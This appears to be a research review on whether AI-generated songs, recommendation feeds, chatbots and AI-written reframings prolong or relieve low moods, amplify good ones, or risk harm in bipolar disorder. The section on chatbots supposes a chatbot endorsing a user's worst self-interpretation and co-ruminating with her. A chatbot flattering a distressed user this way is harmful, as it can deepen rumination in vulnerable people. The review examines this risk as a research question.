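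None of these studies combines generated music, a control group and a measure of wellbeing over several weeks. A programme of four studies under way at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing might. *Development and Evaluation of Individualized Music Therapy for Common Mental Disorders* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme, which studies AI-assisted music for adults with depression, generalised anxiety or insomnia. The participants will all have diagnosed disorders, so even a clear benefit may not carry over to people who want a song after a bad day.

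## Sad music and rumination: when matching a low mood prolongs it

Hides and colleagues suspected that some people used Music eScape to stay in a bad mood. A common worry about sad songs is that they may prolong a low mood by mirroring it, and this applies to generated songs too. In *Sad music depresses sad adolescents*, ter Bogt et al. (2019) question whether troubled adolescents should dwell on music that reflects their unhappiness, since it may make their mood worse. Yet many people find sad songs comforting, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how such songs affect someone who is already sad.

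### How a sad song could keep someone sad

Suppose the woman whose manager criticised her asks for a slow, sad song about the meeting. The song keeps her attention on the meeting and reminds her of other times when she said nothing, which seem to confirm what she wrote in her diary, that she always lets people walk over her. She now feels worse, so a cheerful song would suit her even less, and she asks for another sad one. *Help! I need some music!* (Singh, Vaswani and colleagues, 2023) describes a vicious cycle of this kind, in which mood affects both the music people choose and how they react to it.

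The evidence for the first step, that sad people choose sad music, is mixed. *Mood, Music Choices, and the Emotional Outcomes of Music Listening* (Kinghorn, 2021) reviews some experiments in which people in a bad mood chose energetic, joyful music and others in which they chose music that matched their mood. *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?* (Yoon, Verona and colleagues, 2019) cites two more in which sad people avoided happy music but were no more drawn to sad music than usual.

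There is better evidence for the later steps. According to Singh and colleagues, music brings back more unpleasant memories in people with depression than in other people. In *Sadness and ruminative thinking independently depress people's moods*, Jahanitabesh, Cardwell and Halberstadt used music and personal memories to make people sad, neutral or happy, then tested the effect of rumination. It lowered people's mood whichever mood they started in. A song that leads to rumination can therefore do harm even when the listener is in a fairly good mood.

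Some people also ask for music that matches their low mood. Singh and colleagues collected 2,788 posts about music from a depression forum on Reddit. One user wanted dark music "to cry myself to sleep to", and another accepted that such music could lead to "a bad cycle" but loved it anyway. Songs that people shared for unhealthy purposes had lower valence, and their lyrics contained more blame and more references to the self. The valence result is partly circular, because the researchers counted requests for depressing music as unhealthy.

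The cycle can break at any step. The woman might cry, feel better and go to bed, or she might get bored of the song. The question is how often that happens and to whom.

### People who ruminate with music

*Group Rumination* (Garrido, Eerola and McFerran, 2017) surveyed 697 people recruited through mental health and depression websites. About half had at least mild symptoms of depression. The study measured rumination with music by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "Listening to music reminds me about sad things in my life".

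People who ruminated more with music tended to be more depressed (a correlation of 0.40). They also reported less improvement in mood from the music they chose when sad (−0.30). The second correlation is partly due to overlap between the questions. One statement used to measure rumination was "The kind of music I prefer makes me feel sad", and anyone who agrees with that is unlikely to say that their music cheers them up.

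Neither correlation establishes causation. Ruminating with music may deepen depression, but depression also makes people ruminate, and some will do so while listening to music. A general tendency to ruminate could also lead to both. In this survey, that tendency correlated at 0.45 with depression and 0.38 with rumination with music. Holding it constant reduces the correlation between depression and rumination with music from 0.40 to about 0.28. The remaining correlation may reflect something specific to music, but Garrido and colleagues surveyed everyone only once and acknowledge that they can't establish the direction of the relationship.

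### Experiments with sad listeners

Garrido and Schubert ran two studies that measured people's mood before and after they listened to sad music they had chosen. In *Music and People With Tendencies to Depression*, 175 students each chose a sad piece on YouTube. Feelings of depression rose in students with a strong tendency to ruminate, although these students liked such music. In *Moody melodies*, a larger study of 335 people, depression scores rose in both ruminators and non-ruminators.

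These studies are a poor test of the vicious cycle because people listened in whatever mood they were already in, presumably an ordinary one for many. A sad song can make a contented person sadder without prolonging the sadness of someone who is already low.

In their 2018 experiment, *I Get Knocked Down but I Get Up Again*, Larwood and Dingle made 128 young adults sad, then randomly assigned them to music of their own choice, sad music that the researchers had chosen, or no music. Sadness fell in both music groups, even in people who tended to ruminate. But the three groups did not differ at the end, so there is no sign that the sad music either prolonged the sadness or relieved it. With about 43 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 standard deviations or more. Only the people who had chosen their own music returned to their original level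 of sadness.

Three years later, the same researchers got the opposite result. Larwood and Dingle (2021), in *The effects of emotionally congruent sad music listening in young adults*, made 386 people sad and then had them listen to a sad song they had chosen. Their sadness increased, more so in people who tended to ruminate. Everyone heard a sad song, so the experiment can't show how their sadness would have changed in silence. But sadness induced in an experiment normally fades, so the increase is hard to explain without the music.

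The songs may explain much of the difference. Larwood and Dingle asked about several ways music produces emotion, such as reviving memories or making listeners feel the emotion it expresses. When they took these into account, a tendency to ruminate no longer predicted how much sadder people became. A person's own sad song is often tied to a breakup or funeral, unlike a piece a researcher picks. In the 2018 experiment, people who chose their own music may also have picked something more cheerful.

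In an experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues, 85 young adults watched an upsetting video about COVID-19 and then heard calm, happy or sad music. Calm and happy music reduced their negative emotions, while those who heard sad music felt more negative. Together with Starcke and colleagues' results, this suggests that sad music leaves people feeling worse than happy or calm music does in the minutes after an upset. It is much less clear whether sad music leaves them feeling worse than no music would, which is what "prolonging" a mood would normally mean.

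People outside the laboratory have real reasons to be sad, and they can turn the music off. Over two weeks, Kinghorn asked 157 people about their mood when they started playing music on their phones and again five minutes later. The mood of the music was related to how the listener's mood changed, but a tendency to ruminate generally made no difference. Kinghorn concludes that the situation may matter more than the listener's personality. This is plausible, since even people who often ruminate don't do so every time they listen to music, but five minutes is too short to measure the effect of playing the same song for an hour.

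### Why depressed people choose sad music

Millgram, Joormann and colleagues reported in 2015 that people with depression chose sad music more often than other people did, with 6.5 times the odds of preferring it to happy music. The researchers concluded that depressed people want to feel sad. If so, an AI that generates sad songs on request would help them stay depressed.

Yoon and colleagues doubted this explanation, partly because depressed people usually say they dislike feeling bad and try to avoid it. The explanation also implies that depressed people are partly to blame for their condition. The researchers repeated the experiment with 76 female students, half of whom had major depression, and this time also asked them to explain their choices. Each student heard six 30-second excerpts, including Barber's *Adagio for Strings* and Offenbach's can-can, and chose the one she would most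 like to hear again.

The depressed students were again more likely to choose sad music, but they said they chose it because it was relaxing or low in energy. Sad music is usually slower than happy music, so someone who wants something calming will often end up with a sad piece. Rottenberg, one of the researchers, told the Florida radio station WUSF that the depressed students felt better after listening to the sad music.

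A second task separated sadness from energy. The students heard 84 pairs of short film-music clips and chose the clip they preferred from each pair. The clips were happy, sad, frightening or neutral, and the emotional ones came in high-energy and low-energy versions. Students with depression had a stronger preference for low-energy music than the other students, as Yoon and colleagues expected, but they also had a stronger preference for sad music. The calmness of sad music therefore probably explains only part of its appeal to them.

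Sad music may also offer comfort. *Music Use for Mood Regulation*, a small interview study of young people with tendencies to depression, found that six of seven used music to mirror their mood. One participant was still sad afterwards but felt "it's less heavy and it's like someone understands". That person wanted neither to stay sad nor to become happy, and ratings of sadness before and after the song could easily miss this.

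For people who mainly want calm, a song generator could offer slow, gentle music that isn't sad, and they would lose little by accepting it. Someone who wants to feel understood might hear the same song and feel that what they had written was ignored. Choosing a song for a good reason doesn't guarantee a good result, since someone can put on a sad song to relax and still spend the evening going over an argument.

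### Stress after sad songs on Twitter

In *Music Listening, Mental Health, and Stress*, Abadeh, Noorian and colleagues (2026) also looked for the effect in the tweets of 10,264 Twitter users who had shared links to music. Some had written that they had a diagnosis such as depression, and the researchers compared them with similar users without one. Software estimated each person's stress from the words in their tweets during the hour after they shared a link.

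In the hour after sharing low-valence songs, depressed users had stress scores 14% higher than the comparison group's. The study's summary calls this a "delayed stress increase", but the researchers did not compare stress before and after sharing. The gap may have been just as large beforehand, since depressed people are likely to be more stressed than others at most times of day.

A better reason for doubt is that, in the same study, depressed users' stress was about 15% higher in the hour after sharing music of any kind, so the gap after sad songs was no larger than the gap after music in general. The gap after happy songs was not statistically significant, but Abadeh and colleagues did not test whether it differed from the gap after sad songs. They also warn that their data cannot show cause and effect.

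The researchers then asked a language model to rank 20 songs for a user, one of which had preceded a fall in that user's stress. The score for each ranking was one divided by the position of that song, so first place scored 1 and fourth place 0.25. When the model was given information about each song's valence (how happy or sad it sounded) and how valence was related to stress, the average score was 0.175, no better than the 0.18 expected from a random order. Information about genre raised the score to 0.354.

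### When software keeps supplying the same mood

The cycle might run faster if software automatically supplied the next sad item. Video platforms do this constantly, and *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2025) explains how it could happen. In a model that YouTube engineers described in 2016, the software scores each video on how well it fits the viewer's history and current situation, then turns the scores into probabilities of watching, each proportional to *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of the score.

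In a hypothetical case with only two videos, a sad one with a score of 2 and a funny one with a score of 1, the model gives the sad video a 73% chance and the funny one 27%. If the viewer watches the sad video and the score for similar videos rises to 3, the next sad video gets 88%. The calculation doesn't take sadness into account and would work the same way for basketball videos, though watching too many of those is less likely to make someone miserable.

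Habib and Nithyanand tested YouTube's recommendations using automated accounts with emotional preferences. An account that preferred anger, for example, picked the angriest videos among its recommendations, while another preferred grievance, which includes sadness and discontent. Compared with control accounts, these accounts received more videos that matched their preference, in more prominent positions, and the effect grew over time for negative emotions. It persisted even when the accounts watched videos the researchers had chosen for other reasons.

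Recommendations based only on the current video often matched the emotion more closely than personalised ones did. One gloomy video may therefore be enough for a platform to keep recommending more, even without a long record of someone's bad moods.

Other audits suggest the opposite. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) reports that YouTube's recommendations became less angry along a chain of videos and favoured videos that brought viewers joy, but the results for sadness were inconclusive. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) reports a similar drift towards joy on two political topics. *AutoLike* (2025) reports that TikTok's feed was hard to steer towards sad content in general, but easier to steer when the sadness was tied to a particular topic.

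The results probably differ because Habib and Nithyanand's accounts kept choosing videos with the same emotion. Without such choices, recommendations may drift towards entertainment, while a viewer who keeps picking angry videos will get more of them. The evidence is stronger for anger than for sadness. Automated accounts don't have moods, so none of these audits can show that the recommended videos made anyone feel worse.

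### Ordering a sad song

The woman types that she wants a sad song about the meeting, and the song generator makes one straight away, without having to infer her mood from what she watches. The song will probably sound sad, since grief was the emotion Suno conveyed best in Qi and colleagues' experiment. If matching a low mood does prolong it, a generator can therefore have that effect from the first song.

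She also has to ask for each new song, whereas a feed continues until the viewer stops it. Typing another request gives her a moment to notice that this would be the fifth song about the same meeting. She can also ask for a different ending, with a last verse in which she talks to her manager or sees the criticism differently (reappraisal). But boredom may be one of the more common ways out of a bad mood, and a generator can delay boredom by producing a new song every time.

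The findings about memories could count for or against generated songs. A newly generated song has no old memories attached, which should make it safer than the songs Larwood and Dingle's listeners chose. But lyrics generated from a diary entry about Tuesday's meeting would directly remind the listener of it. An instrumental made from the same entry would avoid this.

Evidence about which lyrics to avoid is limited. Garrido and colleagues asked people to name a song they would play when sad and counted the words in its lyrics. The share of words for negative emotions had almost no relationship with how much the music helped. Songs with more words like "I" and "me" helped slightly less, but the correlation was very weak (−0.11) and may only reflect that ruminators like such songs. Lyrics made from a diary will usually be full of "I", so it would be worth testing whether a song about "she"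 or "you" helps the listener more.

The NoRe students' "maintain" choices don't show whether matching a low mood prolongs it, because nobody recorded whether the songs kept them dwelling on their troubles. An experiment could recruit people on evenings when they already feel low and randomly assign them a sad song from their own entry, a calm song from the same entry, or no song. The researchers would measure people's thoughts and later mood, and ask whether they wanted another song like it, to test whether one sad song leads people to seek more.

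### When a chatbot joins in

Psychologists use the term *co-rumination* for friends who keep discussing the same problem at length. Garrido and colleagues found a musical version of this, in which some people listened to sad songs with friends and talked about sad things. People with at least mild depression did this more than others. The researchers think such conversations can strengthen negative thinking, but can also help if the group offers support or a new way of looking at the problem, for example with a therapist's guidance.

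A chatbot could play either role. Suppose the woman tells one that her manager humiliated her and that she always lets people walk over her. The chatbot can express sympathy for the humiliation without agreeing that she always lets this happen. If it accepts both claims, it endorses her worst interpretation, which a sad instrumental cannot do. A friend would probably change the subject after an hour or mention the time she did stand up for herself. A chatbot can continue for as long as she does, and it can mention that time only if she has told it.

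This is a reason for concern but not evidence of harm. In the British survey that Bodner and colleagues include, a minority of users felt worse after turning to AI for their mental health. Some may have talked themselves into a worse mood with a chatbot's help. Others may have been getting worse anyway, or may have disliked the advice.

An experiment with music roughly parallels the choice between validating a feeling and redirecting attention. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, researchers made people feel lonely and then had them listen to music they had chosen either because it was comforting and validated their mood or because it was happy and distracting. Both kinds reduced loneliness and improved mood, so validating a low mood doesn't necessarily prolong it, at least over a few songs. It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots, because a comforting song ends after a few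 minutes and can't respond to what the listener says next.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to three groups and giving the same chatbot different instructions for each. It would only acknowledge feelings in the first group, turn to a practical step or a different activity in the second, and acknowledge the feeling before moving on in the third. The researchers would measure rumination later that evening and again the next day, and count how often people returned to the same problem. They should not rely on asking which chatbot people liked best, because people may well prefer one that agrees with them, even if another would have helped them stop thinking about the problem.

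## Trying to feel happier through music: experiments on amplifying good feelings

People also use music to make a good mood better. The NoRe students chose "amplify" for about half of their pleasant entries. The woman with the critical manager might do the same on the evening after she wins a new client and he thanks her in front of the team. Some psychologists think that people who try to feel happier can end up less happy, even though amplifying a good mood sounds much safer than playing sad songs after a bad day. Two research groups tested this idea with music and got different results.

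### Trying to be happy during *The Rite of Spring*

In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003) describe an experiment with Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, a complex piece full of clashing notes. One group just listened. A second tried to feel as happy as possible, a third tracked their happiness from moment to moment on a movable scale, and a fourth did both. Before and after the music, everyone rated their happiness and mood on nine-point scales and adjusted a drawn face between a frown and a smile.

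Listeners who tracked their happiness reported less of it on both the numerical scale and the drawn face. Trying to be happy lowered mainly the mood ratings. Schooler and colleagues suggest that people who keep checking how they feel pay less attention to the music and compare themselves with an ideal they never reach. People who listen in order to become happy may also enjoy the music less for its own sake, just as people tend to lose interest in an activity once someone pays them for it.

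The researchers call these results preliminary and don't report how many people took part. They also note that tracking may have made people's ratings more accurate rather than making them less happy, since those who simply listened may have assumed that the music must have cheered them up. They chose Stravinsky partly because such ambiguous music seemed most likely to frustrate anyone trying to be happy, so the experiment tests whether trying can backfire but can't show that it usually does.

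Their second study was about New Year's Eve 1999. In the week before, 475 people said how much they expected to enjoy it, and afterwards they said how much they had. The night fell short of expectations for 83% of them. On a ten-point scale, the average shortfall was 2.4 points for people who had planned a big party, 1.6 for those who had planned a small one and 0.9 for those who had planned nothing.

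Schooler and colleagues conclude that high expectations can lead to disappointment, but this is true almost by definition, because someone who expects a 10 can't be pleasantly surprised. Their figures suggest that high expectations did not make the night less enjoyable. Each extra point of expected enjoyment was associated with 0.82 points more disappointment, which still leaves 0.18 points more actual enjoyment. The better evidence for their theory is that people who planned to spend more time preparing enjoyed the night less than others with the same expectations, though this may only mean that hosting a party is tiring.

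### Does it work with cheerful music?

Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon objected that *The Rite of Spring* is a poor choice for anyone who wants to feel happy. *Can you will yourself happier?* (Jarrett, 2013) describes the two experiments they ran in response. In the first, 167 students listened for 12 minutes to either Stravinsky or an upbeat section of Copland's *Rodeo*. Half of them focused on improving their mood. The others were told to observe their natural reactions and not to try to feel better.

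The students who tried to feel better while listening to Copland were in a more positive mood afterwards than the other three groups. With Stravinsky, trying made no significant difference, according to Pacific Standard's *Positive Intentions, Joyful Music Key to Happiness*. The choice of music therefore explains why trying helped in one experiment and not in the other. It doesn't fully explain why trying did harm in the first experiment, because Ferguson and Sheldon used the same Stravinsky piece and found no significant harm.

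The instructions may explain some of the remaining difference between the results. Schooler and colleagues compared trying to feel happier with ordinary listening, whereas Ferguson and Sheldon compared it with deliberately not trying, which is an unusual way to listen to cheerful music and may have made it less enjoyable. People told to improve their mood may also feel obliged to report that they succeeded. That would exaggerate the benefit with Copland and could hide a small harm with Stravinsky. Schooler's listeners probably felt the same obligation but still reported a worse mood, which makes that result harder to dismiss.

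In Ferguson and Sheldon's second experiment, 68 people came to a laboratory five times over two weeks and listened to 15 minutes of music from a list that ranged from folk to hip-hop. Half thought about their happiness and tried to increase it, after hearing that this was beneficial. The other half concentrated on the music, after hearing that thinking about their happiness could backfire. Only the first group became happier. Both groups enjoyed the music equally and had equally high expectations for the exercise, which is some evidence that expectations didn't cause the difference.

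However, the group that concentrated on the music was slightly happier at both the start and the end. Although these differences were not significant, the other group may have been catching up after an unusually low start, or the happier group may have had less room to improve. As Jarrett notes, the researchers also didn't check what people were thinking about during the music, or whether they tried to become happier at home.

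In the first study of her dissertation, Ferguson (2010) got much the same result as in the later Copland experiment. But in a second study, which followed people over time as they used strategies for becoming happier, those who were *not* trying to become happier gained more. Christopherson's (2011) dissertation, *Can Happiness Be Successfully Pursued?*, reports larger randomised experiments, run by email and online survey, in which neither pursuing happiness (413 people) nor assessing it (175 people) was self-defeating.

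Overall, trying to feel happier seems to do little harm, and it may help when the music is already pleasant. Someone who asks for an upbeat song about her new client is more like the Copland listeners than the Stravinsky listeners. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments heard generated music, and it assumes the song is good. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, listeners recognised ecstasy less often in Suno's music than in music by human composers. If her song is meant to be joyful but isn't, she could end up like the people who tried to feel happy while listening to Stravinsky.

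### Disappointment on a good day

Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, offer a more specific explanation of how the pursuit of happiness could go wrong. People who value happiness more judge their feelings against a higher standard, so they fall short more often. Their disappointment then makes them less happy, whereas a student's disappointment with a grade doesn't change the grade. Mauss and colleagues expected this to happen mainly when things are going well, such as at one's own birthday party, because people then have no excuse for feeling low, as they would after bad news.

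In an initial survey, 59 women in Denver rated statements such as "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me". Among women with little recent stress, those who valued happiness more were less satisfied with their lives and had more symptoms of depression. Among women with a lot of stress, valuing happiness was not clearly linked to either.

In a second study, about half of 69 women read a fake newspaper article claiming that people who make themselves happier become healthier, more successful and more popular. The rest read a version about making accurate judgements. All the women then watched a two-minute film, either of a figure skater winning a gold medal or of a happily married woman's sudden death. Women who had read about happiness felt less happy during the skating film than the other women did, but the article made no significant difference to how they felt during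 the sad film.

The women also rated how much they liked two abstract shapes, because people in a good mood tend to like such things more. This indirect measure gave the same result, so the women probably weren't just answering the way they thought they should. After the skating film, those who had read about happiness were also more disappointed with their own reaction (3.1 on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.7).

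The article made women try harder to feel good during both films, but it made them less happy only during the cheerful one, so trying was apparently not the problem. Mauss and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from judging one's feelings inadequate. This is plausible but not firmly established. Only 35 women saw the cheerful film, the difference in disappointment was barely significant, and some may have been disappointed because they felt less happy, rather than the other way round. A later survey of Spanish women, *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, replicated the link between valuing happiness and poorer wellbeing on only one of three measures.

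An amplified song could backfire in the same way as the fake article. If the woman with the new client is merely pleased, and hears in the chorus that this is the best day of her life, she may wonder why she isn't happier. The song may also make her happier, or she may laugh at it. The risk is probably greater if the application asks for a rating after every song, because rating may prompt her to compare how she feels with how she hoped to feel. None of these studies tested either idea with a generated song. One rating at the end is also much less intrusive than the constant tracking in the Stravinsky experiment.

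### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

Mauss later helped show that her original questionnaire had mixed two attitudes. Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, analysed five samples totalling 1,815 people. Some statements measured how much people *aspire* to happiness, such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me". Others measured how much they *worry* about it, such as "I am concerned about my happiness even when I feel happy". Zerwas and colleagues added two statements about worry and dropped one that may simply have measured unhappiness, "I would like to be happier than I generally am".

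In the three samples with the revised questionnaire, people who worried more about their happiness tended to have lower wellbeing (an average correlation of −0.44). Aspiring to happiness was almost unrelated to wellbeing (−0.05). Most of the links between worry about happiness and poorer wellbeing remained after the researchers accounted for how much people worried in general.

The 159 women in one of these samples, from California, also kept a diary for eight days. Each evening they described the best event of the day and rated statements such as "I feel disappointed about the feelings I experienced during the event". Women who worried about their happiness had more of these negative reactions to good events, and women with more such reactions had lower wellbeing six months later. This held even when the researchers accounted for how much the event would affect the woman's life.

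Zerwas and colleagues did not change anyone's attitude to happiness, so they can't show that worrying about happiness makes people unhappy. Unhappy people may simply have more reason to worry about it. They also didn't test whether worry predicted a change in wellbeing over the six months. But their results suggest that Mauss's original findings are no reason to tell people to want happiness less.

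Why someone asks a song generator for a song may therefore matter more than what they ask for. Two people might type the same request for a triumphant song and pick the same setting. One is enjoying her evening and wants more of it, while the other has had good news but feels flat, and hopes the song will produce the joy she thinks she ought to feel. If the findings carry over to song generators, the second person is more likely to end up disappointed. A diary entry might contain enough clues for a language model to suggest a gentler song.

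### What savouring adds to a good experience

Researchers have tested savouring much more often than instructions to be happy. Savouring exercises direct attention to the experience. People might notice its details, tell someone about it, try to memorise it or remind themselves that it won't last. In theory, this should avoid much of the self-monitoring that seems to have been harmful in the Stravinsky experiment.

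Chen, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of savoring interventions*, combined 20 randomised trials with 4,805 adults. On average, savouring improved mood, wellbeing and symptoms of depression and anxiety by 0.51 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.77 compared with doing nothing special and 0.30 compared with doing some other activity. The 0.30 figure is the better estimate of what savouring itself contributes, and it means that the average person who practised savouring did better than about 62% of those who did something else.

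Even that figure is uncertain. The difference between 0.77 and 0.30 was not statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues seem to have sorted some trials inconsistently, since they list 12 with an active comparison group but count nine in their analysis. They rated only four of the 20 trials as having a low risk of bias. When they corrected for disappointing results that may have gone unpublished, most methods gave a benefit between 0.48 and 0.60, but one gave 0.02. They discount the 0.02 because that method tends to overcorrect when trials differ this much. This is a fair reason, although the range of uncertainty around that estimate, from −0.54 to 0.57, is too wide to support a conclusion either way.

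Exercises that people did in person or on paper had a statistically significant benefit (0.65), but those on computers (0.18) and smartphones (0.52) did not. Only nine trials tested digital exercises, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

In most of these trials, savouring also involved thinking about something pleasant, which alone might improve a person's mood. In *Savor-Aging*, Pancini, Cremaschi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They randomly assigned older Italians (average age about 70) to one of two online programmes, each with six ten-minute activities over three weeks. One programme taught people about pleasant emotions and prompted them to feel some. The other also trained them to notice, strengthen and prolong those emotions. The programmes differ much as a song that matches a happy entry differs from one that amplifies it.

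Among the 76 people in the analysis, unpleasant feelings and depressive symptoms fell over time, but most differences between the programmes were not significant. Pancini and colleagues emphasise that the savouring group improved more consistently and that only this group scored higher on flourishing, a broad measure of wellbeing, straight after the programme. As with Resonance, this doesn't show that the groups differed. The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for amplification, and there was no sign that amplification did harm.

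If these findings apply to generated songs, the benefit probably depends on what the listener does. The woman with the new client would do much more savouring if she wrote down what the client said, listened for those details in the lyrics and sent the song to her sister than if she typed "happy song, good day" and played the result while answering emails. There is little evidence from existing AI tools either way, though Resonance did less for immediate mood than journaling alone.

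### Getting used to triumphant songs

Schooler and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate how quickly they adapt to repeated pleasures. Someone who enjoys a pay rise soon gets used to the higher income and wants another, without noticing that each rise brings less pleasure than the last. Schooler and colleagues think people can form a habit of chasing such gains in this way.

A habit of using songs to amplify good feelings might develop similarly. To use invented numbers, the first song about a good day might raise the woman's mood from 7 to 9 out of 10, and the thirtieth from 7 to 7.3. This weaker effect would harm her only if she asked for more and more dramatic songs to get the old effect back, or if a good day without a song began to feel like a 6 instead of a 7.

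The evidence on adaptation that Schooler and colleagues discuss is mostly about gains in income and status, which last. A song ends after three minutes, and a generator can make the next one sound different, both of which should slow adaptation. The savouring trials are also mildly reassuring, since the benefits did not vary with the length of the programme. But the trials lasted four weeks at most, and comparing different groups of people is weaker evidence about adaptation than following the same people over time. The week with NoRe was far too short to show whether amplified songs lose their effect.

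An alternative is to put the effort into having more good days. Zerwas and colleagues distinguish valuing happiness from *prioritising positivity*, which means arranging one's life to include things one is likely to enjoy. The replication study *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness* recommends prioritising positivity instead in its full title. For the woman with the new client, that might mean going out with her colleagues to celebrate. A song about the day could encourage her to go if it reminds her how much she enjoys their company, but she could also end up staying at home to make it.

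### Remembering a bigger day than the one she had

An amplified song may also change how a person remembers the day, as with the NoRe student whose "quiet hope" became a dramatic song. Schooler and colleagues argue that people often have poor access to how happy they are or were, and infer it from whatever evidence comes to mind. In an experiment they describe, researchers asked students how many dates they had been on in the past month and how happy they had been overall. The answers had a correlation of 0.66 when the question about dates came first, but close to zero when it came second. The students seem to have judged their happiness by their dates only when they had just been reminded of them. A triumphant song could act as a similar reminder, and the student might also reason that she wouldn't have asked for such a song on an ordinary day.

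Savouring itself may strengthen memories. Pancini and colleagues note that earlier researchers suggested it makes good experiences stand out more and so affects how people store them. That would make the good parts of a day easier to recall, but it wouldn't necessarily make them seem better than they were. The evidence here for such exaggeration is indirect.

If she remembers the day with the client as a triumph, she may be more confident with the next one. But the rosier memory could harm her if she relies on it to make a decision, such as whether to stay in a job that is mostly miserable, or if it makes her next modest success seem small. The original diary entry offers some protection if she reads it before playing the song.

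A fairly simple experiment could test whether amplified songs change how happy people remember being. Participants would write about a mildly good day and rate how happy it had made them, then be randomly assigned to hear an amplified song, a song that matched their entry, or nothing. A month later, they would try to recall their rating. If those who heard amplified songs remembered higher ratings than they had given, the songs would have changed their memory. Half of each group could reread their entry before recalling the rating, to test whether that corrects the error.

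### When a good mood is part of an illness

Amplifying a good mood may be risky for people with bipolar disorder. They have periods of *mania*, when they sleep less and feel unusually elated, energetic and self-confident. June Gruber reviewed experiments with people who have the disorder or are at risk of it, and argues that their positive emotion persists abnormally (*Can Feeling Too Good Be Bad?*, 2011).

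These differences can remain between episodes. According to Medindia's *Too Much Of Optimism Could Be Bad In Bipolar Disorder*, a news report on Gruber's work, people in remission from bipolar disorder reported more positive emotion than people who had never had it, whatever film they watched. The films included one of a child crying over his father's death and one of somebody digging through faeces. The same people still felt good when a partner told them something sad face to face.

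The experiments are reasonable evidence that good moods work differently in people with bipolar disorder, but weak evidence that amplifying those moods is dangerous. They compared people with and without the disorder, so they can't show that a cheerful song, or any deliberate attempt to feel better, sets off a manic episode. In *A Review and Synthesis of Positive Emotion and Reward Disturbance*, also from 2011, Gruber described the costs of positive emotion as understudied. Her research group, the PEP Lab, suggests that very intense happiness may bring no extra benefit and may sometimes do harm, but that is no reason for most people to avoid a happy song after a good day.

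Caution still makes sense for people who have had mania, because they risk much worse than a disappointing evening. Someone in the early stages of an episode might write at three in the morning about a brilliant business plan and not needing sleep. A generator set to "amplify" would classify the entry as happy and produce a fast, triumphant song about the plan. The song could easily keep the person awake, though whether it would make the episode worse is unknown. A person with a history of mania could choose calm music at night, and a developer could have the software check for signs such as sleeplessness and grand plans before it offers to amplify a mood.

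## AI-written reframings of negative thoughts

A song that matches or amplifies a feeling starts from the listener's own view of what happened, while other AI tools are designed to change that view. One might help the woman whose manager criticised her to question her belief that she always lets people walk over her. The idea of assisting reappraisal in this way is older than today's chatbots. *Crowdsourcing Collective Emotional Intelligence* (2012) proposed having online workers write the new interpretations, since reappraisal doesn't come naturally to many people. A language model can now write them in seconds.

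### One thought and three reframings

In *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) describe a tool they built for *cognitive restructuring*, a structured form of reappraisal used in cognitive behavioural therapy. The user looks for a "thinking trap" (a biased pattern of thought), then writes a more balanced version of the thought. In the researchers' example, a PhD student whose project has failed thinks, "I'll never complete my PhD".

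The student types in the thought and the situation behind it, and rates the stress at 9 out of 10. A language model then estimates which of 13 common thinking traps the thought falls into. It gives 70% to catastrophising (imagining the worst case), 23% to fortune telling (trying to predict the future) and 7% to overgeneralising. The student picks catastrophising.

Next, the model writes three reframings in the student's voice. In the first, the student admits to imagining the worst and plans to use the experience in later projects. In the second, the student sees the project as a setback on a longer journey and feels sure of doing better next time. In the third, the student is disappointed but can still finish by working hard.

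The student chooses the first reframing and changes "I can use this experience for my future projects" to "I was able to formulate meaningful hypotheses for my next research project". The original sentence could apply to almost any failure. The student's version adds a fact about this project that the model hadn't been given, and it is probably easier to believe on a bad day.

The second suggestion has a flaw that the student might not notice. Being sure of doing better next time is also fortune telling, even though the prediction is more pleasant. A reframing should be more accurate than the original thought as well as more cheerful.

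### A field study with 15,531 people

Sharma and colleagues put the tool on the website of Mental Health America, which offers mental health resources to millions of visitors. Of the 43,347 people who agreed to take part, 15,531 completed the final survey. The researchers divided participants among several experiments. In a group of 1,922, negative emotion eased for 67.6%, stayed the same for 24.6% and grew stronger for 7.8%. Its intensity fell by an average of 1.9 points on a ten-point scale.

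These figures don't show how much the AI contributed, because nobody did the same exercise without it. Writing down a thought and looking for the error in it may help without any suggestions. The people who dropped out may also have been those the tool helped least. If none of them felt better, and the 67.6% applied to everyone who finished, about 24% of those who started would have benefited. That assumption is pessimistic, though, and a 64% dropout rate is low for a free online tool.

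The randomised parts of the study compared versions of the tool. In one comparison, half of 2,165 people could ask for further suggestions that were closer to their situation, more practical or more supportive. Their negative emotion fell by 2.19 points, compared with 1.77 for the other half. This was the only one of five outcomes to differ significantly, so the finding needs replication. People who asked for practical next steps reported better results than those who didn't, but they had chosen to ask and may have had problems that were easier to act on.

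Results also depended on the problem. Emotional intensity fell by 2.31 points for people worried about work, but by only 1.11 for those who felt hopeless, such as one who wrote "I will never be better". A belief about one's whole future is harder to correct with a fact than a belief about one failed project. Lonely people also found their reframings less helpful than average. This is a serious limitation, because hopeless and lonely people may need help the most.

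Users aged 13 to 17 rated the helpfulness of their reframings at 2.87 out of 5, compared with an average of 3.19. They also found the reframings harder to believe and remember. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the language was too complicated, since teenagers wrote more simply than adults. They had the model rewrite its suggestions in casual language that a ten-year-old could follow, and showed these to a random half of the teenagers. Helpfulness rose from 2.77 to 3.17 among those aged 13 and 14, and from 2.76 to 3.19 among those aged 15 to 17. Simpler wording seems to remove most of the gap. It made no significant difference to adults, although some disliked the casual tone.

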